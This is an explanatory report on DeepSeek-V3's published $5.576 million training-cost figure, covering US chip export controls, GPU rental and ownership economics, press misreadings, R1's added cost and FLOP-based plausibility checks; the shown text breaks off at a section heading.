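# The DeepSeek-V3 training cost figure as evidence about Chinese compute

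## DeepSeek, its chips and the claim of December 2024

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In late December 2024 it released a model, DeepSeek-V3, and a paper on how the model was built, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). According to the company, the final training run, which produced the released model, took 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that came to $5.576 million.

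Many readers took the $5.576 million to be the whole cost of a model as good as the best American ones. People cited the figure both for and against US export controls, which restrict the AI chips that companies may sell to China. Both arguments depend on what DeepSeek counted and how many chips the count was based on.

### Where DeepSeek came from

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng founded the fund in 2015. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* traces DeepSeek back to Fire-Flyer, the fund's deep-learning research branch. High-Flyer had already been collecting GPUs for years when DeepSeek began. A GPU, or graphics processor, does many simple calculations at once, which suits both video games and AI.

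In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, the journalist 于 (2023) recorded Liang's account of how the collection grew, from 100 cards in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. The fund's first supercomputer held 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. The second, Fire-Flyer 2, held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and cost 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million). *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, describes how they built this machine in 2021 from a cheaper version of the A100, eight to a server, and got about 83 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's standard server for about 60 per cent of the price. The company's thrift with hardware and its largest documented purchase therefore both predate the export controls.

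High-Flyer set DeepSeek up as a separate company in May 2023. Liang told 于 that DeepSeek's models had no direct connection with trading, and that venture investors were wary of paying for research with no early product, so the fund itself supplied money. In the same article, 于 cites a Chinese business magazine's count that no more than five companies in China had more than 10,000 GPUs, High-Flyer among them. Many Western readers first saw DeepSeek described differently. Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*, introduced it as a company that "began as a hobby". That may be true, but High-Flyer had one of the larger private stocks of AI chips in the country.

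### What training is, and how to measure it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training is the process of finding good values for those numbers. The computer takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. It then compares the prediction with the token that follows and slightly adjusts every parameter it used in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The computer repeats these steps many times in a long stage called pre-training. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens in this stage for V3. Afterwards the developers extend the length of text the model can handle, and in post-training they use worked examples and rewards to make it a helpful assistant.

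Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each such operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and total FLOP is the usual measure of a training run's size. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, however many FLOP it performs. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which uses 2,048 × 24 = 49,152 GPU-hours every day.

Converting between GPU-hours and FLOP requires knowing the chip and its utilisation, which is the share of its peak speed that a training run achieves. An and colleagues measured about 220 trillion FLOP per second on each of their A100s in plain matrix multiplication. At that speed, an A100 performs 220 trillion × 3,600, or about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, in an hour. It performs fewer in a real training run because chips spend part of the hour waiting for data and for each other. Two companies could therefore train the same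 model with the same number of FLOP and report very different GPU-hours.

The waiting matters a good deal for a model like V3. Its 671 billion parameters are far too many for one chip, so engineers divide the model among many chips, which must constantly exchange results. V3 is also a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion parameters, about 5.5 per cent of the total, which are called the active parameters. This design saves arithmetic, since the work per token depends mainly on the active parameters. But it adds traffic between chips, because the sub-networks sit on different chips and each token's data has to travel to the ones it needs. The speed of the links between chips, which the US rules had limited in the H800, therefore becomes a serious constraint.

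### The chips and the export rules

Nvidia's A100 was the standard chip for training AI models when High-Flyer bought its 10,000. Its successor, the H100, was the first of the Hopper generation and about three times as fast in arithmetic. On 26 August 2022, before the H100 reached the market, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell either chip to China, according to Nvidia's filing, cited in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). A general rule followed on 7 October 2022.

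That first rule applied only to chips that exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit on the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia designed its China chips around the link-speed limit, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes. It slowed the links, left the arithmetic speed unchanged, and sold the results in China as the A800 and the H800. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek Debates* that the H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has lower network bandwidth. An H800 GPU-hour therefore provides as many FLOP as an H100 GPU-hour if engineers can keep the slower links from delaying the work. DeepSeek's engineers put much of their effort into this, scheduling the traffic between chips to run while the chips were calculating.

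The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, closed the gap a year later. It dropped the link-speed test in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (17 October 2023). A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old arithmetic limit or a new limit on "performance density", which is arithmetic speed per square millimetre of silicon. For data-centre chips, CSET gives the thresholds as a performance score of 4,800, or a score of 1,600 combined with a density of 5.92. CSET suggests that officials may have worried that Chinese companies would otherwise make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

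The new rule was due to take effect in mid-November 2023. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had hoped to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then. But on 23 October the government told the company that the controls on its A100, A800, H100 and H800 applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). By the following February, Fortune (2024) reported, China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had fallen from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage.

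For its next chip, the H20, Nvidia had to reduce arithmetic speed itself. The H20 still has a lot of memory, and higher memory bandwidth than the H100, which makes it better suited to serving users than to training. When Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025, it was the only one of these chips that Chinese model makers could still buy legally. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too (Nvidia, 2025). The government granted some licences in August, but sales under them brought in only about $60 million, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

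| Chip | Compared with the H100 | On sale to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Older; about a third of the arithmetic speed | Until 26 August 2022 |
| H100 | – | Never |
| H800 | Same arithmetic speed, slower links | From its launch in 2023 until 23 October 2023 |
| H20 | Much lower arithmetic speed, more memory | From 2024 until 9 April 2025 |

The H800 could be legally sold to China for only a short time, but that was long enough for a Chinese company to have bought 2,048 of them in 2023. The later rule that ended sales did not apply to chips that had already arrived, so the cluster in the V3 report is not evidence of smuggling.

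### From the V3 report to the share fall

The V3 report came out in late December 2024, but wider attention came a month later. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Its results were comparable to those of o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had announced in September 2024. On 27 January shares in chip companies fell sharply.

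DeepSeek had built R1 on top of V3, but Patel and colleagues observe that the R1 paper contained no figure for the computing. The available figure was for V3 and did not cover the extra work that turned V3 into R1.

### Five quantities

The debate that followed mixed up five quantities: the computing used in one training run, the price of that run, the computing used to develop the model as a whole, the chips a company has, and the computing power of a country. Any inference from DeepSeek's figure about Chinese computing depends on the steps from each quantity to the next, and every step needs evidence beyond the V3 report.

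Of the five, DeepSeek measured and published only the computing used in the final run. It gave the figure in GPU-hours, but stating it in FLOP allows a fair comparison with runs on other chips.

DeepSeek calculated the price of the run by multiplying the GPU-hours by a rental price of $2 an hour, which it said was an assumption. But the company wrote of "our cluster", and Patel and colleagues describe it as mostly running its own data centres, so the $5.576 million is roughly what somebody else would have paid to rent the same machine time. An owner pays at the start, for far more chip-hours than any one run needs. An and colleagues had themselves compared renting with owning, and estimated that two years of cloud rental could cost as much as buying a dedicated cluster.

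Development compute is all the computing that goes into making a model, including experiments, failed runs and the generation of training data. DeepSeek said in the V3 report that its figure left out earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which engineers retrain a model with one component changed or removed to see what that component contributes. Liang told 于 in 2023 that replicating a published model takes a few tries, while research requires "all kinds of experiments and comparisons" and so more computing power. V3 contained new methods, so it was at least partly research in Liang's sense.

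A company's fleet is all the chips it can use. Unlike the first three quantities, it is a stock, since the chips exist before the run and remain after it. The number of chips used in a run is a minimum for the size of the fleet, which can be much larger. Patel and colleagues write that DeepSeek and High-Flyer share their GPUs and use them for trading, serving users, research and training. An and colleagues add that researchers often need to train several models at the same time, which they say requires tens of thousands of GPUs or more.

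High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s have about one and a half times the computing power of the V3 cluster's 2,048 H800s, although they outnumber them almost five to one. Analysts add up mixed chips in "H100-equivalents". An A100 has only about a third of the H100's speed, so 10,000 of them make about 3,200 H100-equivalents, while each H800 counts as one.

The scale is far larger for the country as a whole. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s, Hopper chips with more memory than the H100, were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. This undelivered stock is nearly 300 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months, under a licensing arrangement that Washington opened in January 2026.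 In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

It is also unclear which chips belong in a national total, because Chinese companies can rent computing in data centres abroad. A count of the chips in China will therefore differ from a count of the chips that Chinese companies can use. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, even if the data centre is outside China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

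## How the $5.6 million figure is calculated

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates the figure in a small table near the start. It lists the GPU-hours for each of three training stages and multiplies them by $2 per GPU-hour. The table below repeats those numbers and adds the time each stage would take on all 2,048 chips, at 49,152 GPU-hours a day.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Days on 2,048 chips | Price at $2 an hour |
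|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | 54.2 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | 2.4 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.1 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training makes up about 96 per cent of the total. Context extension, in which the engineers trained the model to handle texts of 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens, adds about 4 per cent. Post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, or about two and a half hours on the full cluster. Any large mistake in the total would therefore have to be in the pre-training figure.

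DeepSeek gave enough detail to recalculate the pre-training figure. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the cluster, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is 180,000 × 14.8 = 2,664,000 GPU-hours. The cluster provides 49,152 GPU-hours a day, so this would take 2,664,000 ÷ 49,152 = 54.2 days, which fits the company's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

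Multiplying the rate by the number of tokens gives exactly the figure in the table, which suggests that DeepSeek calculated it from a rounded rate instead of adding up logged hours. If the true rate was between 175,000 and 185,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, the total could be off by up to 74,000 GPU-hours, or about $150,000, in either direction. That is too little to matter here. The figures are consistent with each other, but that does not show whether 2,048 H800s could process a trillion tokens in 3.7 days.

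### The assumed rent

DeepSeek's assumption of $2 an hour is in line with what H100s cost on one-year contracts in late 2024, but below on-demand and spot prices. Most of the data are for the H100, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the H800. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a monthly survey of more than 100 companies that rent out chips or rent them from others. According to SemiAnalysis, an H100 in the last quarter of 2024 typically cost $1.90 to $2.10 an hour on a one-year contract and $2.85 to $3.15 on demand, while the firm's index of spot prices stood at $3.91.

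Chinese rental prices were similar. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* reported that monthly H100 rents in China had fallen during 2024 from 120,000–180,000 yuan to about 75,000 yuan ($10,500). The article gives this as the price of one card, but that would be more than $14 an hour, far above any other quote. The figure makes sense as the price of the usual eight-card server, which comes to about $1.80 per GPU-hour.

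Cyberport's *AISS Technical Specifications* (2024), a document for a Hong Kong scheme that subsidises computing, gives a much higher price. It lists a server with eight H800s at HK$320,000 a month, or about $7 per GPU-hour. This is one of the few published prices for the H800 itself, but it is a list price in a subsidy scheme, so it is probably weak evidence of what a large customer would have paid.

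| Rent per GPU-hour | Price of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours | Comparable price in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2.8 million | None of the quotes above is this low |
| $2 | $5.6 million | One-year contract, fourth quarter |
| $3 | $8.4 million | On demand, fourth quarter |
| $4 | $11.2 million | Spot index, fourth quarter |
| $7 | $19.5 million | Hong Kong list price for the H800 |

DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip-hour is a fair price for a customer who signs a one-year contract, but the V3 run needed the cluster for only about 57 days. A year's contract for 2,048 chips at that rate costs about $36 million, so an outsider would have paid only $5.6 million for the run if it had found other uses for the chips during the remaining ten months. Renting on demand for the run alone would have cost $8 million to $9 million at the prices of the time, assuming a provider had that many linked chips available.

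The dollar figure also changes with GPU rental prices, even though the amount of computing stays the same. According to SemiAnalysis, the one-year rental price fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026, which would put V3's run at $4.7 million and then $6.6 million. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of actual transactions at $2.74 in mid-October 2026, which would put the run at $7.6 million. Chinese rents seem to have moved less. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* mentions an H100 unit, apparently an eight-card server, offered in Zhejiang in August 2026 for 76,000 yuan a month, almost exactly KrASIA's price from 2024.

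### What owning the chips would cost

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* says outsiders do not know for certain whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips. If it owned them, one guide to the price is a Financial Times report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*, that traders in a Shenzhen electronics market sold H100s for $23,000 to $30,000. Interconnects uses $30,000. heise's *DeepSeek* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of $1.6 billion for servers with DeepSeek's whole stock of 60,000 GPUs, or about $27,000 per GPU averaged over four kinds of chip.

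At $23,000 to $30,000 each, 2,048 chips cost between $47 million and $61 million. This is eight to eleven times the $5.6 million figure, and the owner has to pay it before training anything. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would take 16 to 20 months to cost as much, a little less than the two years that DeepSeek's engineers once estimated for their older A100 machine.

The run uses up only a small part of that purchase. An owner who keeps the chips for four years and runs them constantly gets about 72 million GPU-hours out of them, so the hardware costs roughly $0.66 to $0.86 per GPU-hour and V3's share is about $2 million. Electricity adds perhaps 11 cents per GPU-hour, based on Interconnects' figure of more than $10 million a year for a cluster of 10,000 chips. Buildings, networks and repairs add more, and chips that stand idle half the time cost twice as much per useful hour. Even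 so, $2 an hour does not look like an attempt to understate the cost of machine time, since an owner who kept the chips busy might well have paid less.

### The caveat, and how the figure lost it

DeepSeek gave the $5.576 million figure and said in the next sentence that it excludes the costs of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". DeepSeek did not say how large those costs were.

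Even careful readers missed DeepSeek's caveat that the figure was not the full cost. Interconnects called it "deceptive" to price a model by the market rent of the GPUs used in its final training run. It later added a note about the caveat, after a reader's prompting, and the article now mostly criticizes the public reaction.

Some later accounts are unclear about where the number came from. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, depending on the source. Those are outsiders' estimates of a wider set of costs, whereas DeepSeek published the $5.576 million figure itself, in dollars, in a table. The research group Epoch AI calculated about $5.3 million for pre-training by repeating DeepSeek's multiplication with DeepSeek's inputs.

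Early reports also correctly attributed the figure to V3. In his notes on the V3 release, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that training took 2,788,000 H800 GPU-hours and cost an estimated $5,576,000. He compared this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many GPU-hours to train.

When R1 later drew press attention, journalists attributed V3's cost to it. On 27 January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek "made its new R1 model in two months for under $6 million", about 3 to 5 per cent of the reported cost of OpenAI's o1. Both the two months and the $6 million are figures for V3. The comparison with o1 is even less reliable, because it compares the rental value of one training run with a reported sum that may have covered much more.

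Scott Nover wrote in GZERO Media that DeepSeek claimed it needed only $6 million in computing power "to develop" R1. Describing the figure as the cost of developing a model rather than training it matters more than naming R1 instead of V3, because development includes the experiments that DeepSeek had left out.

A company can own $1.6 billion worth of hardware and use $5.6 million worth of its time on one run, so DeepSeek's larger total spending does not contradict the $5.6 million figure. Other writers noticed that the company must have spent far more and concluded that the figure was false. The headline of Windows Central's *DeepSeek's $6 million R1 cost-efficient model training might be a ruse*, for example, sets the $6 million against a reported $1.6 billion and 50,000 GPUs.

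Corrections appeared quickly. Patel and colleagues compared treating the figure as the total cost to mistaking one item on a product's bill of materials for the cost of the whole product. S&P Global reminded its clients that the V3 paper covered only the final run and excluded talent, research and experimentation. Epoch AI complained that public discussion of R1 often confused pre-training with the reinforcement learning that followed.

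### What R1 added

DeepSeek published a training cost for R1 eight months after releasing the model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025 with the cost in a supplementary table. The table uses an assumed price of $2 per H800-hour and also appears in the revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

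| Stage | GPU-hours | Price at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero, the largest item, was a preliminary model that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to the V3 base model, meaning V3 before its post-training. In each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, a program scored them, and training made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

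For R1 itself, the engineers therefore went back to the V3 base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, and applied reinforcement learning. They then used the resulting model to assemble a larger set of examples for another round of fine-tuning, and finished with more reinforcement learning aimed partly at general helpfulness.

These numbers are also consistent. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, which makes 101,376 and 40,960 GPU-hours respectively. (The company also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", though it is closer to 3.3.) The table covers slightly more than V3's because it includes a preliminary model and data creation. It still leaves out the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on A100s with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model.

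Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost of training R1 from V3, Epoch AI had estimated it at about $1 million, more than three times the figure DeepSeek later gave. Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model wrote at each training step. It used 65,536, a number from DeepSeek's earlier work, but the true number was 512. Although this input was 128 times too high, the estimate was off by much less, probably because the answers were longer than Epoch AI assumed or the chips ran far less efficiently than in pre-training. Epoch AI was still right that the reinforcement learning cost much less than training the base model.

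News outlets soon misread the new figure too. CTV News reported that DeepSeek had "spent" $294,000 on training R1, much less than the figures reported for American rivals. heise's *Deepseek-R1* called the costs "once again significantly lower than previous estimates". Most of those earlier figures included the cost of a base model, which the $294,000 does not. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly reported that the $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model.

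V3's training and the R1 work took 2.935 million GPU-hours in total, or $5.87 million at $2 an hour. Fortune's "under $6 million" for R1 was therefore nearly correct as a price for the final runs, but only by luck, since nobody outside DeepSeek knew the GPU-hours for R1 at the time. Confusing the two models made little difference to the total because R1 added only about 5 per cent to V3's cost. Treating the price of the final run as the cost of the whole effort was a far larger mistake.

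## Whether the GPU-hours are plausible

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to estimate how much arithmetic the training needed. Dividing that amount by the reported GPU-hours gives the speed at which each chip must have worked. That speed is within what an H800 can do and in line with what other companies get from similar chips, so it gives no reason to think the reported GPU-hours are too low.

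### The speed of each chip

Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. For V3 only the active parameters count, so the total is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

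Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion FLOP per second. An H800 can perform at most about 989 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, and twice that on 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the work. V3's utilisation was therefore about 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak, or 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI did the same calculation in early 2025 and got 23 per cent of the 8-bit peak, because it assumed a slower version of the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), describes the faster version.

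The rule counts only multiplications by parameters, so it leaves out some of the work, mainly in attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones in the text. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule. That raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the speed to 386 trillion FLOP per second, or 39 per cent of the 16-bit peak. They also report a measured speed of 385 trillion FLOP per second, which is close to the calculated speed, although both figures depend on DeepSeek's own data.

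Some of the speed was lost because each chip spent about 2 seconds of a 19.9-second training step waiting for its turn in the sequence of work. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to move data instead of calculating.

### The comparison with Llama 3.1

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is a useful comparison because Meta trained it on a similar amount of text with H100s, which do arithmetic as fast as H800s. It is a dense model, so every token uses all of its parameters. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the rule gives the same FLOP figure. Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which has data on the whole model family, gives the GPU-hours.

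| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| FLOP, by the rule | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours | 2.664 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |
| FLOP per second per chip | 343 trillion | 341 trillion |

The chips that trained V3 and Llama differed in speed by less than 1 per cent. Llama needed about 11 times as many operations per token and 5 per cent more tokens, which accounts for nearly all of the gap in GPU-hours. Using the fuller count of operations for both models, V3's chips were about 12 per cent faster, but most of the gap still comes from the number of operations.

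Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025) treat the elevenfold gap as a rough measure of how much computing DeepSeek's methods saved at similar performance, but warn that the two models differed in several ways. For the saving from mixture of experts alone, they prefer an estimate of about sevenfold, from an earlier experiment that compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model that used the same FLOP per token.

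The equal speeds also hide a difference in number format. Meta trained Llama with 16-bit numbers, while DeepSeek's 8-bit numbers allowed its chips to go up to twice as fast. Nvidia's *Performance Summary Archive* lists speeds for both models with 8-bit numbers on 1,024 H100s. In the September 2025 release, each chip processed 302 tokens a second for Llama 405B and 1,297 for V3. On these numbers V3 needs about 4.3 times less chip time per token, not 11 times less. The chips performed 763 trillion FLOP per second on Llama and only 338 trillion on V3, so V3's design gives up more than half of the chip's achievable speed in return for far fewer operations. (The benchmark measures speed only. It does not show that Meta could have trained Llama in 8 bits without harming the model.)

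### How DeepSeek saved computing

The reduction in operations comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Each token passes through 61 layers in sequence, and all but the first three contain 256 "routed" experts and one shared expert. In each of these layers, a small router scores the routed experts for the token and sends it to the eight with the highest scores. The shared expert processes every token. Epoch AI calculated from V3's configuration file that the routed experts hold 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses one thirty-second of the routed experts' parameters, or about 20 billion, plus the parts of the model that all tokens pass through.

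This works well only if the tokens spread evenly across the experts. Otherwise the chips that hold popular experts delay the rest. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on adding an adjustable number to each expert's score. After each training step, the software lowered this number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The number affected which experts a token went to but not how much weight their outputs received. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the load stayed balanced throughout training.

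Using 8-bit numbers makes each operation faster, though the number of operations stays the same. They also take up half as much memory as 16-bit numbers and half as much capacity on the links between chips. But they are less precise. An 8-bit number can take so few values that when a group of numbers shares one scale, a single very large number can force the small ones to zero. DeepSeek therefore used small groups, with a separate scale for every 128 numbers in the data passing through the model and for every 128-by-128 block of parameters.

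DeepSeek's engineers also found that Hopper chips keep only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products. In one test this caused errors of up to nearly 2 per cent, so their code moved the running totals into more precise storage at short intervals. They kept attention and a few other sensitive parts of the model in higher precision, which is one reason the gain was less than twofold, as Interconnects points out. Before using the method on V3, they tried it on two smaller models, of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of a 16-bit run's.

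The remaining problem was traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's routed experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so most tokens had to travel to other servers and back at each of these layers. Epoch AI estimated that if all this traffic used the links between servers, just sending tokens to their experts during prediction would take more than 11 days. The return trip and the traffic needed to adjust the parameters could easily bring the total above the 55 days that pre-training lasted.

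DeepSeek says communication between chips would have taken about as long as calculation if the two had not overlapped. Its main solution was DualPipe, a scheduling method that feeds small batches of text through the model from both ends of the chain of chips. DualPipe pairs the prediction step of one batch with the adjustment step of another, so the chips can send data for one batch while calculating for the other.

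The engineers also reduced traffic between servers by sending each token to at most four of them. A token crosses to each server once, over a network that carries about 50 gigabytes a second per chip. NVLink, Nvidia's faster link between chips in the same server, then carries it to the right chips at about 160 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia slowed the H800's NVLink connection from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, according to Zhao and colleagues. Because of this, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single multiplications across chips and depends heavily on NVLink. But the worst bottleneck was communication between servers, which also slows H100 clusters. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report by Nvidia's engineers, estimates that traffic between servers would take up nearly half of each training step for V3 on H100s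 with standard methods. Much of DeepSeek's work on speeding up communication between chips would therefore have been worth doing even without export controls.

### Independent checks

Epoch AI concluded in early 2025 that the GPU-hours were "if anything high" for a model of this design, and found no evidence of underreporting. It based this on the total FLOP and a general sense of what chips achieve. Later checks used other formulas or timed the model on real machines.

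Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, applied general training-cost formulas to V3 and got 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours. He called the agreement with DeepSeek's figure remarkably good, but it is partly luck, because two errors in his calculation partly offset each other. He counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, where chip makers count two, which halved his total. He also assumed that DeepSeek trained mostly on texts of 32,000 tokens, when the pre-training length was about 4,000, which raised his total by about 60 per cent. Correcting both errors gives about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as DeepSeek's fuller count. At the chip speed he assumed, 300 trillion FLOP per second, that would take 3.4 million GPU-hours. His calculation is therefore better evidence for the amount of arithmetic than for the GPU-hours,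 which depend on his assumed speed.

Timing the model on real chips is a better test. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, August 2025) reports that Llama 405B, tested on up to 2,304 H100s, reached a utilisation of about 54 per cent with 16-bit numbers and 43 per cent with 8-bit numbers. By comparison, V3's 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak looks low rather than suspiciously high. The report's benchmarks of a 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek model are for Nvidia's newer GB200 system. It also mentions a cost of $5 million per training run for DeepSeek, but this seems to be the company's own figure.

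Nvidia's timings of V3 on H100s come closest to a direct test. The table below converts them into the GPU-hours that training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take.

| Measurement | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reported pre-training | 2,048 H800s | 1,543 | 2.66 million |
| Nvidia, September 2025 | 1,024 H100s | 1,297 | 3.17 million |
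| Nvidia, March 2026 | 1,024 H100s | 1,412 | 2.91 million |

DeepSeek's reported speed is 9 per cent above the best that Nvidia's engineers published more than a year later. Nvidia used chips with faster links and made its test slightly easier by forcing the tokens to spread evenly across the experts. DeepSeek was probably faster because it wrote its software for one model on one cluster, while Nvidia was tuning a general-purpose package and says that its settings may not be the best possible. It is less likely that DeepSeek exaggerated. Nvidia's H100 tests also use communication code that DeepSeek had released. If DeepSeek's chips had matched Nvidia's March 2026 speed instead, pre-training would have cost about $500,000 more at $2 per GPU-hour.

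Such timings depend heavily on software. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* reports a top speed for V3 of 918 tokens a second, apparently per chip, on Nvidia's newer B200. Nvidia got 2,790 from the same type of chip with its own software. A slow result from another team would therefore be weak evidence that DeepSeek's speed was impossible. More timings should follow, since Nvidia says that MLCommons, an industry consortium, has made training V3 one of its standard speed tests.

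### What the checks cannot detect

These checks make a large error in the reported GPU-hours unlikely, though smaller errors are harder to rule out. If pre-training had taken ten times the reported GPU-hours, the chips would have run at only about 3.5 per cent of their 16-bit peak, or DeepSeek would have used 148 trillion tokens.

Anyone can check V3's size by downloading its parameters, but the number of training tokens is known only from DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek gives 14.8 trillion, which Epoch AI considers reasonable for a model of this scale. If the true number were 20 trillion, pre-training would have taken 3.6 million GPU-hours, and every speed test above would give the same result.

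The checks also don't account for interruptions, and DeepSeek's figure seems to leave no time for them. Zhao and colleagues report a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on the full cluster. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.25 days, or 2.667 million GPU-hours, within about 0.1 per cent of the published figure. Yet the same paper lists server crashes, GPU failures and memory errors among the problems that often force long runs to restart. DeepSeek did say that it never had to roll V3's training back to an earlier saved state, but it was describing how smoothly the model learned, so the statement may not cover hardware failures. The published GPU-hours are probably what the run would take at a steady speed, excluding time the cluster spent stopped or repeating lost work.

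Llama gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Patel and Nishball put Meta's utilisation in pre-training at 41 per cent, which would imply about 26 million GPU-hours. The reported total was 30.84 million, or 18 per cent more, though some of the extra hours were probably spent on later stages of training. Adding 18 per cent to V3's total would add about 500,000 GPU-hours, or $1 million.

The arithmetic also can't rule out an abandoned attempt. If DeepSeek had started training V3 at full scale, found a fault and begun again, it could have counted the first attempt as prior research, which its figure excludes. The arithmetic can't show which chips DeepSeek used either, because H100s would have needed about the same number of GPU-hours. Only DeepSeek's own description of its cluster identifies the chips as H800s.

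## Whether so little computing was a break from the trend

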